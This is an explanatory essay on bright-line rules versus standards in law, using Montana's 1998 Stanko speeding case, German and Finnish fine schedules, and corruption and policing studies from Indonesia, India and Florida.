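At about eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, Stanko overtook a highway patrol officer, Kenneth Breidenbach, on a rural two-lane highway. Breidenbach followed him for about eight miles and clocked him at a steady 85 mph. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the day was clear, the road was dry, and the only other traffic was a couple of oncoming cars. Stanko was driving a nearly new Camaro. He was 50, drove about 50,000 miles a year and said he had never had an accident. But the road was narrow, hilly and curving, with no shoulders and occasional frost heaves, which are bumps that freezing ground pushes up.

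Breidenbach testified that 85 mph was unsafe there. He didn't say what speed would have been safe, and he identified no fault in Stanko's driving other than the speed. A jury convicted Stanko, and when he took the case to a higher trial court, a second jury convicted him too.

In December 1998 the state supreme court reversed the conviction four to three. It held that the part of the law making unreasonable speed a crime was too vague to satisfy the state constitution's guarantee of due process.

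Justice Terry Trieweiler's majority opinion relies heavily on the oral argument, in which the judges asked the state's attorney general, Joseph Mazurek, what speed would have been reasonable where Stanko was stopped. Mazurek couldn't say. They then asked at what speed the driver of a new car in perfect order could be sure of obeying the law on a clear, dry day with light traffic. He said that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's judgement. When a judge suggested that the driver wouldn't know, Mazurek agreed, but said that the statute provided "a lot of good guidance".

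The guidance was a list of factors: traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade and width of the highway, its surface and the view ahead. Trieweiler objected that the law gave these factors no weights or order of priority, and that it left individual officers to weigh them. The patrol had about 190 officers on the road, and Mazurek confirmed that they had no specific guidelines on when a speed became a violation and that each used individual judgement. In the majority's view, the legislature had left a basic question of policy, how fast is too fast, to whichever officer was on duty.

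Trieweiler added that finding a reasonable speed on Stanko's road would require calculating sight distance and stopping distance, which engineers normally do before they put up a sign. Working through the calculation supports him. The officer had kept Stanko in view while following 249 to 374 feet behind, so the majority took that as the minimum distance a driver could see ahead. If the distance was 374 feet, an alert driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, could stop within it from about 68 mph. US highway engineers conventionally assume a slower reaction of 2.5 seconds and gentler braking, at about a third of gravity, which lowers the speed to 46 mph. Two careful people using the same formula for the same road could therefore reasonably arrive at answers 22 mph apart.

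The same calculation, however, counts against Stanko. At 85 mph even the alert driver needs about 530 feet to stop. If the view was as short as 374 feet in places, Stanko was going too fast on either set of assumptions. Justice Jim Regnier argued something close to this in dissent. He described a more hazardous road than Trieweiler did, with steep hills, sharp curves, no-passing zones and side roads from which ranchers might pull out with hay for their cattle. The officer had testified that at 85 Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill.

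This decided the case for Regnier, because under an established principle, a person whose conduct a law clearly covers can't complain that the law would be vague for somebody else. The majority accepted the principle but denied that Stanko's driving was clearly unlawful. So the judges disagreed about 85 mph on one stretch of highway at least as much as about constitutional doctrine. They split four to three on whether that speed was clearly prohibited, which is some evidence for the majority's view that it wasn't. Two juries had found Stanko guilty, but a jury decides only whether a speed was unreasonable, and people can agree on that afterwards without having been able to predict it.

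Chief Justice J. A. Turnage wrote a shorter dissent, arguing that the law had stood since 1955 and that other drivers had apparently had no trouble understanding it for 43 years. This point is weaker for about half of that period, when the numerical limit gave drivers something definite to go by and, with a fine of $5, few had reason to hire a lawyer. But it still has some force, because from 1955 to 1974 Montanans drove in daylight under much the same wording without a number.

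The court said that the state could still use its reckless and careless driving laws to prosecute people who lost control of a vehicle or endangered others, but could not punish speed alone without telling drivers which speed was unlawful. For about five months after the ruling, police had no general daytime limit to enforce. In 1999 the legislature adopted one, which was 75 mph on the interstates.

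### Vagueness and negligence

Trieweiler drew on US Supreme Court decisions about vague penal laws. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) gives two main reasons for striking such laws down: they may trap innocent people who had no fair warning, and they leave officers and juries free to apply them in arbitrary or discriminatory ways. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) the Court called the second reason the more important. California had made it an offence for people who loitered or wandered the streets to refuse police "credible and reliable" identification, but left each officer to decide what counted as credible. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under this law about fifteen times in less than two years.

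*City of Chicago v. Morales*, decided six months after Stanko's case, concerned an ordinance against gang members loitering. An officer who saw a suspected gang member and someone else standing around "with no apparent purpose" could order both to leave and arrest them if they didn't. Chicago police issued more than 89,000 such orders in three years. The Court struck the ordinance down, mainly because it gave officers almost no guidance for deciding whether a purpose was apparent.

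*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is harder to reconcile with *Stanko*. A federal law imposed a long minimum sentence on people caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies, and it counted as violent any felony that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime and estimate its risk. The Court found this hopelessly uncertain. But Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a test such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

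Montana's speed law was the kind Scalia approved, because the jury had to judge actual driving on an actual road. A federal court following *Johnson* might well have upheld it, but Montana's judges were interpreting their own constitution and were free to demand more. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), an antitrust case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law is full of instances where a person's fate depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Drivers can also slow down to stay clear of a reasonable-speed law, and one doing 60 on Stanko's road that morning would have had little to fear.

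The majority's complaint about fair notice, taken alone, is too broad, since it would threaten every law that contains the word "reasonable". Its complaint about officers' discretion is stronger. On a highway where the average speed is 74 or more, most drivers are arguably going too fast, nobody has been hurt, and the officer can pick any of them. Police had the same kind of discretion over Lawson and the people on Chicago's street corners.

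This also helps explain why courts don't strike down negligence law for vagueness, even though it requires everyone to take reasonable care and almost never specifies how much. One reason is that negligence usually leads to compensation instead of punishment, and the Supreme Court tolerates more imprecision in civil laws because a mistake has less severe consequences for the defendant. Another is that a negligence case normally begins with an injury and the injured person brings the claim, so no official is choosing among thousands of people who all did roughly the same thing.

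Criminal laws against careless or reckless driving are a harder case, because officers enforce them and can do so before anyone is hurt. The Montana court left them standing, although "endanger" is as much a matter of degree as "reasonable". The difference is that an officer enforcing them must point to something like swerving across the centre line or losing control on a bend, which a driver can recognise as dangerous at the time, whereas Breidenbach could point only to a speed. Speed is also the one feature of driving for which the legislature could easily have set a number, while nobody has a number for a surgeon's or a childminder's duty of care.

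That leaves laws like California's Basic Speed Law, which also lets an officer cite a driver for speed alone, but alongside a numerical maximum. The law matters mostly in fog, rain or heavy traffic, where a driver has an obvious reason to slow down. Mazurek couldn't say how fast a driver could legally go on a clear, empty road, but in California the maximum is posted on a sign.

### Driving to the edge

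A driver who knows exactly where the penalty begins also knows how fast they can go without being penalized. If the limit is 65 mph, a driver who would happily do 60 has no legal reason to drive that slowly. If the fine jumps at 20 mph over the limit, a driver who has decided to speed has a reason to stay just below that threshold.

Germany is a good place to study this behaviour because its fines rise in steps that are the same for everyone and cameras do most of the enforcement. At the time of the research by Traxler and colleagues, a driver caught outside a town at 20 km/h over the limit paid €30 and received no penalty points. At 21 km/h over, the driver received a point and a fine of €63.50, which rose to €93.50 after a reform in February 2009. Further steps included those at 25, 30 and 40 km/h over. In a survey of about 1,000 licensed drivers, roughly half placed each step correctly.

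The researchers then examined more than 150,000 speeding tickets from stretches of Autobahn with a limit of 100 km/h. They fitted a smooth curve to the recorded speeds and compared it with the number of drivers just below each step. There were 36% more drivers than the curve predicted just below the step at 25 km/h over the limit, and 42% more just below the step at 30 km/h over.

The first of these peaks is at a measured speed of 129 km/h. German authorities subtract 3% from the camera's reading and round down, so a car measured at 129 goes on the ticket as 125, exactly at the step. A driver who aimed for 125 on an accurate speedometer would have been 4 km/h below the peak, which suggests that some drivers knew about the deduction and allowed for it.

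The fine rose by only €10 at that step. But the penalty points also rose, and a driver caught twice in a year at more than 25 km/h over the limit could lose their licence for a month. The points and the risk of a ban may have mattered more than the fine to drivers who stayed below the step.

Most speeders did not aim to stay just below a step in the penalties. Traxler and colleagues describe the bunching as modest, and they found none at the steps from 40 km/h over the limit upwards, even though crossing the 40 km/h step brought a driving ban. They suggest that people driving that fast either care a great deal about speed or don't expect a camera. On the single-lane roads, where the readings led to no tickets, they found a 17% excess of drivers below the step at 15 km/h over the limit and a statistically insignificant 5% excess below the one at 10 km/h over.

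Finnish drivers don't bunch at all, even though the step in their fines can be far larger. The fine for speeding is fixed at between €140 and €200 up to 20 km/h over the limit. Beyond that, it depends on the driver's income and has no ceiling. Rasmus Ristolainen, an ice hockey player, was fined about €120,000 in 2019. In *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, Kaila (2026) linked tickets from police cameras to tax records and found that the distribution of speeds was perfectly smooth at the cutoff, even for drivers in the top quarter by income, whose fines jumped by about €500 on average.

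Drivers did care about money. Those just above the cutoff, whose fines were about €200 larger on average, were 15% less likely to commit another traffic offence in the next six months than those just below it, and high earners accounted for most of the drop. After a year, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. Kaila concludes that many drivers don't understand the schedule until they receive a bill, and then gradually forget it. If he is right, the step in the Finnish law is as exact as the German ones but less predictable in practice, because drivers have to calculate the fine from their net monthly income and number of dependants.

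This limits the usefulness of fines that rise smoothly, even though they would best match a smooth rise in danger. Traxler and colleagues estimated that replacing Germany's steps with a finely graded scale would be an improvement only if it confused no more than 12% of drivers into ignoring the fines. The estimate depends on their model of why people speed, but it puts a number on the benefit of a bright line's simplicity, which can then be weighed against its errors.

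### What uncertainty does to drivers

If people drive right up to a known limit, an uncertain one might hold them back. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2026) develops this idea for negligence law. When everyone knows exactly how much care the law requires, people cluster at that level whether care costs them a little or a lot, because doing slightly less makes them liable for the whole accident and doing more earns them nothing. Uncertainty about the required level smooths out this jump in liability. Each extra bit of care then lowers the chance of liability a little, so people choose different levels of care depending on its cost to them.

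The same reasoning applies to Montana's highways. Suppose drivers believe that the speeds at which different troopers would write a ticket follow a bell curve centered on 80 mph, with a standard deviation of 5 mph. A driver passing a trooper would then expect a 16% chance of a ticket at 75, 50% at 80, and 84% at 85. Slowing from 80 to 75 reduces the risk of a ticket, and so does slowing from 75 to 70. Under a strictly enforced limit of 80, slowing below 80 does not reduce that risk.

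In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model, uncertainty worsens the incentives of people whose costs are near the middle, for whom the known requirement was about right, and improves them for people at either extreme. Whether the population as a whole gains depends on how many of each there are. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also acknowledge an older finding that uncertainty can lead some people to take excessive care and, when it is very great, lead others to give up trying to comply. A nervous driver doing 55 on an empty Montana interstate and a confident one doing 95 could both be responding to the same standard. That makes coordination harder, because they may be on the same road.

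Bright lines also make it easier to see when the state isn't enforcing a law. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue that when officials leave a rule unenforced, people learn fairly clearly that the state lacks the capacity to enforce it, and can then break it to some extent without being punished. When officials don't act under a standard, people learn less, because the officials may have thought the conduct was acceptable.

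An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. A driver thinks the local patrol is equally likely to be active or overstretched. Under a numerical limit, an active patrol would stop someone going 20 mph over it 60% of the time, and an overstretched one 10% of the time. The driver passes a trooper at that speed and is not stopped. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patrol is active falls from 50% to 31%. If a reasonable-speed law replaces the limit, and troopers would consider this speed unreasonable only half the time, the chances of a stop fall to 30% and 5%. A driver who is not stopped then lowers the estimate only to 42%, so the standard loses less of its deterrent effect.

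Almendares and Gilbert conclude from this that a state may increase compliance by replacing a rule with a standard, if the standard hides how little the state can enforce. Lawyers usually expect compliance to fall, because they assume that standards cost more to enforce. The argument fits the way an official tolerance becomes common knowledge among regular commuters, who learn that nobody gets a ticket for driving 70 in a 65 zone.

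It fits Montana less well. Drivers there went faster after the number disappeared, although the old limit had already clearly signaled weak enforcement. The legislature had set the fine at $5, so drivers could tell it had little interest in enforcement without studying the patrol's habits. Perhaps the vaguer law made some people more cautious and the end of the federal limit made more of them less cautious, but the averages can't separate the two effects. Still, drivers who had treated 55 as optional for twenty years had little reason to feel threatened by "reasonable and prudent", at least until a trooper pulled them over.

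## Cheap proof and resistance to corruption

After a trooper pulls a driver over, the state may have to prove the violation. Under a 65 mph limit, it needs a radar reading and some evidence that the radar worked. Under a reasonable-speed law, it also needs testimony about the road, the weather and the traffic, and the lawyers then argue about whether the driver's speed was reasonable.

Kaplow treats the difference as a matter of cost. A rule usually costs lawmakers more to create, and a standard usually costs more each time someone uses it, whether that person is a judge looking at past conduct or a citizen deciding what to do. Let *D* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving each time someone applies it, and *n* the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper overall when

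*D* < *s* × *n*

Speeding is common, so small savings per case add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state spends $2 million more on engineering studies and signs for numerical speed limits than it would on enacting a "reasonable and prudent" standard, but saves $150 on trying each contested ticket. The numerical limits would pay for themselves after about 13,300 contested tickets. If police write 100,000 tickets a year and drivers contest 5% of them, that would take less than three years.

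For rare accidents, such as a hot-air balloon landing on a highway, it is cheaper to require reasonable care and let a court decide what that meant in each case than to write a detailed rule. A rule about launch sites, wind speeds and fuel reserves might cost $200,000 in expert time and save $30,000 per trial. If such landings lead to one lawsuit every ten years, the rule takes 67 years to pay for itself. Legislators would also have to write rules for hundreds of other odd accidents, most of which will never happen.

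Court time may be the smaller part of the saving, even for speeding. At $100 an hour, Montana's 614 extra hours under its reasonable-speed law would be worth about $61,000, which would cover little of the cost of a statewide programme of speed studies. But *n* also includes every driver's decision about how fast to go. Saving a tenth of a cent on each of a million trips a day would come to $365,000 a year.

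A clear violation doesn't guarantee a cheap trial. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) describes a study of how courts in 109 countries handled two of the simplest disputes, evicting a tenant who hasn't paid and collecting on a bounced cheque. The facts in such cases are about as definite as a radar reading, yet the procedures were slow and cumbersome. A rule saves only the cost of deciding what the facts amount to. That saving can still be large, because negligence or recklessness may depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and the court has to hear witnesses and paid experts and decide whom to believe.

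Kaplow's inequality compares the costs of applying two laws and assumes that officials apply both. Some violations, however, are so expensive to find that nobody looks for them.

### A cruder law that someone will enforce

Governments often ban or cap an activity that most economists would prefer to tax. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, explain this by the cost of catching violators. In one of their examples, a tax on Sunday liquor sales would let people who badly want a bottle pay extra for it. But a shopkeeper could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to find out. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the store, and any passer-by who sees it open can complain.

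Their model uses polluting factories that all do the same amount of harm. Some gain more from operating than the harm they do, and the rest gain less, so the ideal law would close only the second kind. The enforcer, who might be an inspector or an angry neighbour, gets a fixed reward for each conviction and doesn't care which kind of factory is convicted. Proving a violation in court costs the same under the ban as under the tax, but the enforcer can see a breach of the ban for free and has to pay for an investigation to learn whether a factory has paid its tax.

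Some invented numbers show how the result comes about. Each factory does 6 units of harm. A quarter of the factories gain 10 from operating, and the others gain 2. Proof costs 1 and an investigation costs 3.

1. If nobody enforces anything, every factory operates. The average result per factory is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − 6 = −2.
2. If someone enforces a ban, every factory closes, including the worthwhile ones. The result is 0.
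3. If someone enforces a tax of 6, only the worthwhile quarter stays open. The result is 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1.

The tax is the best law if someone enforces it. But a conviction costs the enforcer 4 under the tax and 1 under the ban, so the choice depends on the reward.

| Enforcer's reward per conviction | Result under the tax | Result under the ban | Better law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −2 | −2 | neither works |
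| Between 1 and 4 | −2 | 0 | ban |
| Above 4 | 1 | 0 | tax |

In the middle row, the ban is the better policy even though it closes factories that should stay open, because in practice everyone would ignore a tax.

The tax in the bottom row works even though many factories cheat. Enforcers investigate only if they expect to find enough cheats to cover the cost. With a reward of 6, they break even when 60% of the operating factories evade the tax, since 0.6 × (6 − 1) = 3. They then investigate just often enough to make the expected fine equal the tax, which means a fifth of the factories if the fine is 30. A factory that gains only 2 from operating therefore closes, because it would lose money whether it paid or cheated.

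The result assumes, among other things, that the activity does more harm than good on average. If three-quarters of the factories were the worthwhile kind, leaving them all alone would yield 2, so a ban, which yields 0, would be worse than no law. The model also treats investigation costs as transfers, although an inspector's hours are a real expense. Counting them would lower the tax's result in this example from 1 to about 0.8, without changing the ranking.

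The assumption most likely to fail is that detecting a breach of the ban takes no effort. A shop can sell liquor through the back door. Glaeser and Shleifer note that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks still borrowed through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. Tax evasion can also become easier to detect. If every till reported the time of each sale to the tax office, the case for banning Sunday sales on these grounds would largely disappear.

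A government could instead raise the enforcer's reward above 4 and keep the better law. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that larger rewards also tempt enforcers to bring false cases.

A tax can be worded as exactly as a ban and is not a standard. The model applies to speed limits because investigation takes time. A trooper can tell in a second or two that a car is going faster than 65, but needs longer to find out whether its driver is dangerous. A law against only dangerous driving might cover the right people but rarely be enforced against them.

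### What an official can sell

An officer who decides whether someone drove dangerously can take a bribe for either answer, and a superior who wasn't there will struggle to show that the decision was wrong. If the question is only whether the car exceeded 65, the officer can still take a bribe to stay silent or report a false reading, but both conflict with a fact that other people may be able to check. A superior or a court can ask for the radar record. Under a zoning law with a height limit, a neighbour can count the storeys. For such reasons, Shleifer and two co-authors recommended in 1996 that Russia's legal reforms use bright-line rules.

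This argument assumes that officials have less opportunity to take bribes when a violation depends on a definite fact, and that someone who can check that fact will do so. Indonesia's truck weight limits are a hard test of both assumptions, because a weight limit is as exact as a speed limit and a scale is easy to read.

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, had surveyors ride with truckers on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh between November 2005 and July 2006. Posing as drivers' assistants, the surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments, which came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost. The drivers had little reason to overpay in front of the surveyors, because they kept whatever was left of a fixed sum for expenses.

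By law, a weigh station should ticket any truck more than 5% over the weight limit and make the driver unload the excess immediately. Of all trucks, 84% were more than 5% over the limit, and 42% were more than 50% over. Officials ticketed only 3% of the overweight trucks, and the other drivers paid a bribe and drove on.

The bribe rose by about 36 cents for each extra ton, so the officials were in effect charging a graduated fee. It discouraged overloading a little, but probably far too little. Engineers usually estimate that road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so a truck 50% over the limit does about five times the damage of one at the limit.

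The drivers of two-thirds of the trucks within the weight limit also paid, though they should have had no reason to. Presumably an official who controls both the scale and the exit can make trouble for a truck of any weight.

The same trips included police and army checkpoints, where officers also collected money. They mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments. The average checkpoint payment was about 68 cents. Weigh-station payments averaged $8.60 a trip, or roughly $4.30 at each of the two stations on a route. So officials enforcing an exact limit collected about six times as much per stop as officers who almost never cited a violation. Unloading cargo and appearing in court are expensive, and because nearly everyone breaks the weight limit, officials can threaten nearly everyone with both.

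Olken and Barron had no comparison road with a vague weight law, so their figures can't show whether drivers would have paid more or less in bribes under a ban on "unreasonable loads". The trucks also came from firms that had agreed to cooperate. But the study refutes the strong claim that an exact limit leaves officials no opportunity to take bribes.

The price of a bribe also depends on the penalty it avoids. A second paper by Glaeser and Shleifer, *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001), argues that large, rare penalties invite corruption. A certain fine of $100 and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine cost a driver the same on average, but a driver facing the $10,000 fine would gain from paying any bribe smaller than the fine. Small, routine penalties for breaking precise requirements give violators less to gain from a bribe. Glaeser and Shleifer add that where officials are extremely corrupt,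 having no rule may be best, since violators would bribe their way out of any rule. Their evidence is mostly historical, including accounts of American railroad owners bribing judges and legislators in the late nineteenth century, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

### Exact and inexact requirements in one office

Delhi's licensing offices allow a closer comparison because the same officials enforced both exact and inexact requirements. To get a permanent driving licence, an applicant had to prove age and residence, wait at least 30 days after getting a learner's licence, and pass a road test. The road test required an examiner's judgment, while the other requirements depended on papers and dates.

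In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) randomly divided 822 driving-licence applicants into three groups. They offered the first group a bonus for getting a licence within 31 days, offered the second free driving lessons, and asked the third, the comparison group, simply to apply. Everyone who got a licence then took a surprise driving test. In the bonus group, 69% knew so little about handling a car that the tester refused to take them on the road, compared with 61% in the comparison group and 11% in the lesson group.

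Most successful applicants had hired an agent, a private go-between who knew the office. Of the agents' clients, 12% took the official road test, compared with 94% of those who applied alone. The average applicant in the comparison group spent about 1,130 rupees, while official fees were 450, and nearly all of the excess went to agents. Only seven people reported bribing an official directly.

Learning to drive did not help much in the official test. Among people who started without an agent and took the test, 65% of those who could drive got their licence without a retest or an agent, compared with 74% of those who couldn't. Bertrand and colleagues think that examiners failed people arbitrarily to push them toward agents. The published version of the study, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, reports that the lesson group was somewhat more likely to obtain licences, so skill may have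 helped a little.

The researchers then sent actors to 224 agents with different stories, to find out which requirements an agent could get around.

| The actor's problem | Agents who said they could get the licence |
|---|---|
| Cannot drive and has no time to learn | 100% |
| No proof of age | 80% |
| No proof of residence | 50% |
| Needs the licence in under 30 days | 8% |
| Cannot return to the office for the photograph and forms | 5% |

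Agents ordinarily charged 1,280 rupees, and only about 60 more for people who couldn't drive. They wanted considerably more when applicants lacked papers or needed a licence quickly, and sometimes refused to help.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials can most easily bend the requirements their supervisors can't verify. A supervisor can quickly compare the issue dates of two licences, but can't tell from a file whether the applicant knew how to brake. This is the best evidence in the three studies that exact requirements resist corruption, but it rests on only a few requirements, which also differ in other ways. For example, a birth date is as exact as a waiting period, yet four in five agents could get around the proof of age, perhaps because forging a document is easier than altering an office's own records.

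The result was still bad for road safety, because the office enforced the 30-day wait quite strictly but sold exemptions from the only requirement that directly tested whether someone could drive. A government might try to fix this by replacing the examiner's judgement with a measured score, for example from sensors on a test track, but the people running the sensors might also take bribes.

### Who pays for the reading

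Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factories hired and paid the auditors. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants against fixed limits. The limit for particulate matter from a boiler stack was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with "backchecks", in which engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning. Under the existing system, auditors reported 7% of factories over the particulate limit, while the backchecks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the backchecks found 19% in that range.

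The backchecks did not bunch just below the limit as the audit reports did. They would have if there were an innocent reason for the bunching, either that factories had cleaned up just enough to comply or that the regulator had chosen a limit most of them could barely meet. Many auditors had probably measured nothing. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some factories were far cleaner than their reports suggested, which makes sense if inventing a number just under the limit cost an auditor less than documenting a very low one.

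An auditor who made up a reading was like an officer who writes down a lower speed than the radar showed, except that the auditor was working for the person who wanted the lower number. A factory could also arrange a misleading reading without a dishonest auditor. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters or run its boiler gently that day, much as drivers brake for a camera and then speed up.

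The researchers and the regulator then tried a reform on 473 factories. They left the pollution limits alone and changed the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen half of the plants:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges backchecked 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

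Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. Auditors still reported 39% of the factories under the new terms as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

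The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For instance, a factory could have offset auditors' higher pay with a larger bribe if nobody had been checking the readings.

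The Gujarat limits had moved corruption to the measurement, but they also made it possible to expose, because two people can measure the same smokestack and compare results. That would be harder if the law required factories to take "adequate care". This had done little good by itself. The regulator already had the formal power to strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it assumed that the audits were worthless and barely reviewed them, so an auditor had little to fear from reporting a number that anyone with the right equipment could have disproved.

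Every trucker in Aceh knew about the payments, so curbing them seems to have required wider publicity. Olken and Barron presented their early results at a press conference in April 2006, and the provincial newspaper led with the story for four days. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in the province fell by more than a quarter. The size of the drop varies with the statistical method, but the paper also reported a police raid on an illegal checkpoint at about that time.

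The cost of checking reduces the saving that makes rules attractive in Kaplow's comparison. The reformed audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice what factories had been paying, not counting the backchecks. A state can avoid most of that expense when a false reading would save someone only a small fine. But when the reading decides whether a factory stays open, a state that doesn't pay for checks should expect many false readings just under the limit.

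## Equal treatment by officers and by cameras

Defenders of bright-line rules also argue that such rules treat people equally. A speed limit is the same for every driver, and someone who suspects unfair treatment can point to others who drove just as fast and paid smaller fines.

Equal treatment can mean giving the same penalty to drivers who go equally fast on the same road (equality by speed) or to drivers who are equally dangerous (equality by danger). The two differ because speed is only a proxy for danger. If a trooper gives identical tickets to two drivers doing 74 mph, one well rested and the other awake for 20 hours, the trooper has treated them equally by speed but not by danger.

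A speed limit can provide equal treatment only to drivers going the same speed. A reasonable-speed law aims to treat equally dangerous drivers the same, but checking whether officers had done so would require measuring how dangerous each driver was. Speed is measurable, so researchers can check whether people who drove equally fast received the same penalty. They have done this most thoroughly in Florida, where a statute sets the fine for each range of speeds.

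### Nine miles per hour over the limit

| Speed in a 65 mph zone | Basic fine in Florida |
|---|---|
| 66 to 70 | none, only a warning |
| 71 to 74 | $25 |
| 75 to 79 | $100 |
| 80 to 84 | $150 |
| 85 to 94 | $175 |
| 95 and above | $250 |

These amounts come from the Florida Senate's *Amount of penalties* (2025) and are the same in its 2014 text of the law. Court costs and local surcharges are extra. UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing* gives the total in most counties as $135 for driving 9 mph over the limit and $205 for 10 mph over. Both speeds add the same number of points to a driver's licence, so the extra 1 mph changes only the amount owed.

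Goncalves and Mello (2021) used a $75 increase in the speeding fine to look for racial discrimination in the Florida Highway Patrol in *A Few Bad Apples?*. Officers typically know a car's speed before they stop it, but they are free to write a lower speed on the ticket. According to Econofact's summary of the research, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), more than 30% of the patrol's speeding tickets from 2005 to 2015 were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the point where the fine increases, and less than 1% were for 8 or 10 mph over.

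Drivers on the German Autobahn produced the bunching by staying just under a speed at which the fine rises, but in Florida the officers produce it. About a third of Florida officers almost never write a ticket for 9 mph over the limit. If drivers were deliberately holding their speed there, these strict officers would also catch them at 9 mph over.

The officers don't profit from the fines, which go to the county. In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello (2025) think officers give discounts mainly to avoid traffic court. They estimate that raising a fine by $125 makes a driver about 40% more likely to contest the ticket. The officer who wrote a contested ticket is supposed to attend the hearing.

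Whatever the motive, white drivers got the discount more often. Of the tickets that officers wrote to white drivers, 34% were for 9 mph over, compared with 25% of those to minority drivers (Black and Hispanic drivers in this research).

### Ruling out differences in driving

A gap of 9 percentage points doesn't prove discrimination, because officers may have stopped minority drivers at higher speeds and been less willing to excuse them for that reason. This can't be checked directly from the tickets, which show the speed the officer wrote down, not the radar reading.

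Goncalves and Mello got around the problem by using the strict officers as speedometers. Because these officers give no discounts, their tickets show roughly how fast the drivers whom police stop at a given place and time are really going. The comparison then has three steps:

1. Find the share of white drivers' tickets at exactly 9 mph over, first among lenient officers and then among strict ones. The difference is what a white driver gains by meeting a lenient officer.
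2. Do the same for minority drivers.
3. Subtract the minority gain from the white gain.

For example, suppose strict officers write 1% of each group's tickets at 9 mph over the limit, while lenient officers write 48% of white drivers' tickets and 42% of minority drivers' tickets at that speed. The lenient officers' share is higher by 47 points for white drivers and 41 points for minority drivers, so white drivers have a 6-point advantage. These numbers are invented, but the actual advantage was also about 6 points.

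Speed could still account for some of the white advantage in discounts. Lenient officers give fewer discounts to faster drivers, so a group that drove faster would receive fewer even from a fair officer. In the online appendix to *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello estimate the size of this effect. Using strict officers' tickets, they subtract the share of minority drivers ticketed at each speed from the share of white drivers ticketed at that speed. They then multiply the difference by the chance that a lenient officer gives a minority driver at that speed a discount. If 12% of white drivers and 10% of minority drivers were going 12 mph over the limit, and 60% of minority drivers at that speed got a discount, this would add 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 percentage points to the white advantage without any discrimination. At speeds where the minority share is larger, the contribution is negative.

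Summed over all speeds, the real figures came to 0.65 points, or about 11% of the advantage. Even when Goncalves and Mello chose the discount rates that would make speed matter most, speed explained only 41% of the advantage.

The method assumes that strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. In their working paper, Goncalves and Mello (2018) found that, within the same area and period, lenient officers wrote about as many tickets as strict ones and gave about the same share of them to minority drivers. These tickets exclude drivers whom officers let go with a warning. If officers excuse white drivers for violations that would earn a minority driver a ticket, the white drivers they do ticket are worse offenders on average, and the 6 points understate the discrimination. Adjusting for how often each officer ticketed each group of drivers did not change the result.

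The appendix reports that discounts reduced contesting more among minority drivers than among white drivers. An officer who cared only about staying out of court would therefore have had a reason to favour minority drivers, so that motive would not explain favouring white drivers.

### How many officers

Most officers in the data wrote hundreds of tickets, so Goncalves and Mello could repeat the comparison for each officer. They estimate that 42% of officers discriminate. They count every strict officer as non-discriminating, because an officer who gives no discounts can't give them unfairly. Among lenient officers, the estimate is about 70%. It stays near 70% in regions where almost every officer is lenient, which suggests that many strict officers would also discriminate if they started giving discounts.

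How much officers favor white drivers varies a lot. In the working paper, the median officer was 3 percentage points more likely to give a white driver a discount, a difference small enough that the officer may not have noticed it. For an officer at the 90th percentile, the difference was almost 13 points, which is much harder to miss.

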